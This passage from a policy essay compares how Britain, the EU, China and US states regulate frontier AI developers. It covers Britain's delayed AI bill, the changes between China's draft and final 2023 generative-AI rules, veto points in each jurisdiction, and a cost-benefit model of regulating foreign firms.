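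The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and both break-ins happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such tests, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the defence succeeds, the Act will do little about accidents before a model's release, which is roughly the exemption Microsoft wanted in 2023. Illinois's audits and California's general business practices law would then reach further into the laboratories than the EU's Act.

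### Why Britain has no AI bill

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Two and a half years later it has not introduced a bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will first seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls the proposal the Manchester Compact. It would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

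The directors of the government's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham on 29 November to warn that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September, and more than a hundred parliamentarians back the safety measures that ControlAI campaigns for. Some Labour activists want a bill partly for the sake of Britain's influence. Coleman (2026) argues in *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy* that such a policy would secure Britain's place in international decisions about AI, but concedes that Burnham's constituents are probably not very worried about the subject.

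Musicians, authors and publishers want a law requiring AI developers to disclose which works they trained on. In 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly added this requirement to a data bill, and the government had the Commons remove it each time. A general AI bill would give its supporters another chance to pass it, so ministers have a reason to prefer narrower laws, such as their planned cybersecurity legislation.

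Technology companies and ministers who want American investment and good relations with Washington are on the other side. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the government was holding the bill back partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Ministers also disagree about how far rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Burnham has divided responsibility for AI among four departments, which *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions* (Wilson 2026) calls a mistake. The division helps opponents of a bill because no single minister has to deliver one.

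The government can defend its order of priorities. Most frontier developers are American, and Britain is a smaller market than the EU. If a developer made 3 per cent of its sales in Britain and 15 per cent in the EU, leaving the EU would lose it five times as much revenue as leaving Britain, so Britain has less power to insist on its own rules. But the G20 works by consensus, and both the United States and China belong to it, so if Britain waits for the compact before legislating, any member can delay British law.

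### How Chinese companies influence the rules

In China, nobody can fund a candidate against an unfriendly legislator, and advocacy groups can operate only within limits set by the state. Companies can still press their interests by commenting on draft rules, helping write technical standards, and dealing with ministries and city governments that want economic growth.

China's Cyberspace Administration, which oversees the internet, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, appeared on 13 July and took effect on 15 August.

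| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public | Research and internal use expressly exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month limit |
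| Fines where other laws set none | Up to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must uphold them |

The draft required developers to guarantee that their training data was true, which no developer could do for billions of pages. The final text required only that they try to ensure this, much as the third draft of the EU's code did for copyright.

Outsiders cannot tell which comments mattered, because the Cyberspace Administration did not publish them. It wrote the draft alone, but seven bodies issued the final rule, including the state planning commission and the science and industry ministries. These bodies are responsible for growth, so their involvement probably helped the companies. The final version also added articles that encourage innovation and shared computing power. Officials who feared falling behind the United States had a reason to listen to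 the companies, just as American legislators listen to warnings about China.

Companies won concessions on cost, where part of the state shared their interest, but none on political control of content, the aim that mattered most to the Party. The rule is only partly comparable to SB 53 because the rule's main purpose is to control what people read.

### Who can block and who can speak

| | Who can block a rule | Who can speak | Where the developers that would pay are based |
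|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Either chamber, 41 senators, usually the President | Anyone, with unlimited spending on elections | At home |
| EU | The Commission, by not proposing it; Parliament; four or more states with over 35% of the population | Anyone, but developers get extra meetings | Mostly the United States, with Mistral in France |
| Britain | The government, by not introducing a bill | Anyone, including MPs and peers | Mostly the United States; Google DeepMind is in London but has an American owner |
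| China | Party leaders and rival ministries | Companies and approved experts, mostly in private | At home |

Companies have the most chances to stop a law in the United States. In Britain they need to persuade only a few ministers, which takes much less money than an American campaign and leaves outsiders little to measure. A British prime minister with a majority could also pass a law quickly, without opposition votes. Safety advocates there may do better to focus on the Prime Minister than on public opinion.

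### Are foreign firms easier to regulate?

A government has less to lose from burdening a foreign company, whose workers and most of whose shareholders live elsewhere. Let B be what a rule is worth to a country's residents, C its cost to the company, and h the share of that cost that falls on those residents. Let p be the chance that the company's home government retaliates, and R the damage if it does. The rule is worth having if

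B > hC + pR

Suppose a rule is worth €2 billion to residents and costs the company €5 billion. If the company is domestic and residents bear 80 per cent of the cost, they lose €4 billion, so the government should refuse the rule. If the company is foreign and residents bear only 10 per cent, they lose €0.5 billion, so the government should adopt it. But a 20 per cent chance of tariffs that do €10 billion of damage would raise the expected loss to €2.5 billion, and the government should then refuse the rule.

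Europe's record fits both parts of this calculation. France objected to the rules for general-purpose models when it had a developer of its own to protect. According to LobbyControl, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen postponed a €1 billion competition fine on Google in March 2026, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

Comparing American states removes the risk of tariffs as a factor. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, does not require outside audits, but Illinois, where none of them has its headquarters, does. New York's maximum fine is three times California's. Illinois also had the advantage of acting after the companies had accepted California's SB 53, so where the companies are based may explain only part of the difference.

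Foreign companies can also threaten to leave. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat. Customers who depend on American models would lose a lot if a company left. Mistral uses the fear of that loss to sell its own models, which customers can run on their own equipment. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has told French legislators that Europe has two years to build its own AI or become permanently dependent (The Next Web). If Europe succeeds, it will have less to fear from American companies leaving, but more domestic developers will lobby against its rules.

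Rules are also harder to enforce against a company that tests its models in another country. California's attorney general sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The Commission has a law written for such models and can impose far larger fines, but in early December it was still reading the companies' answers.
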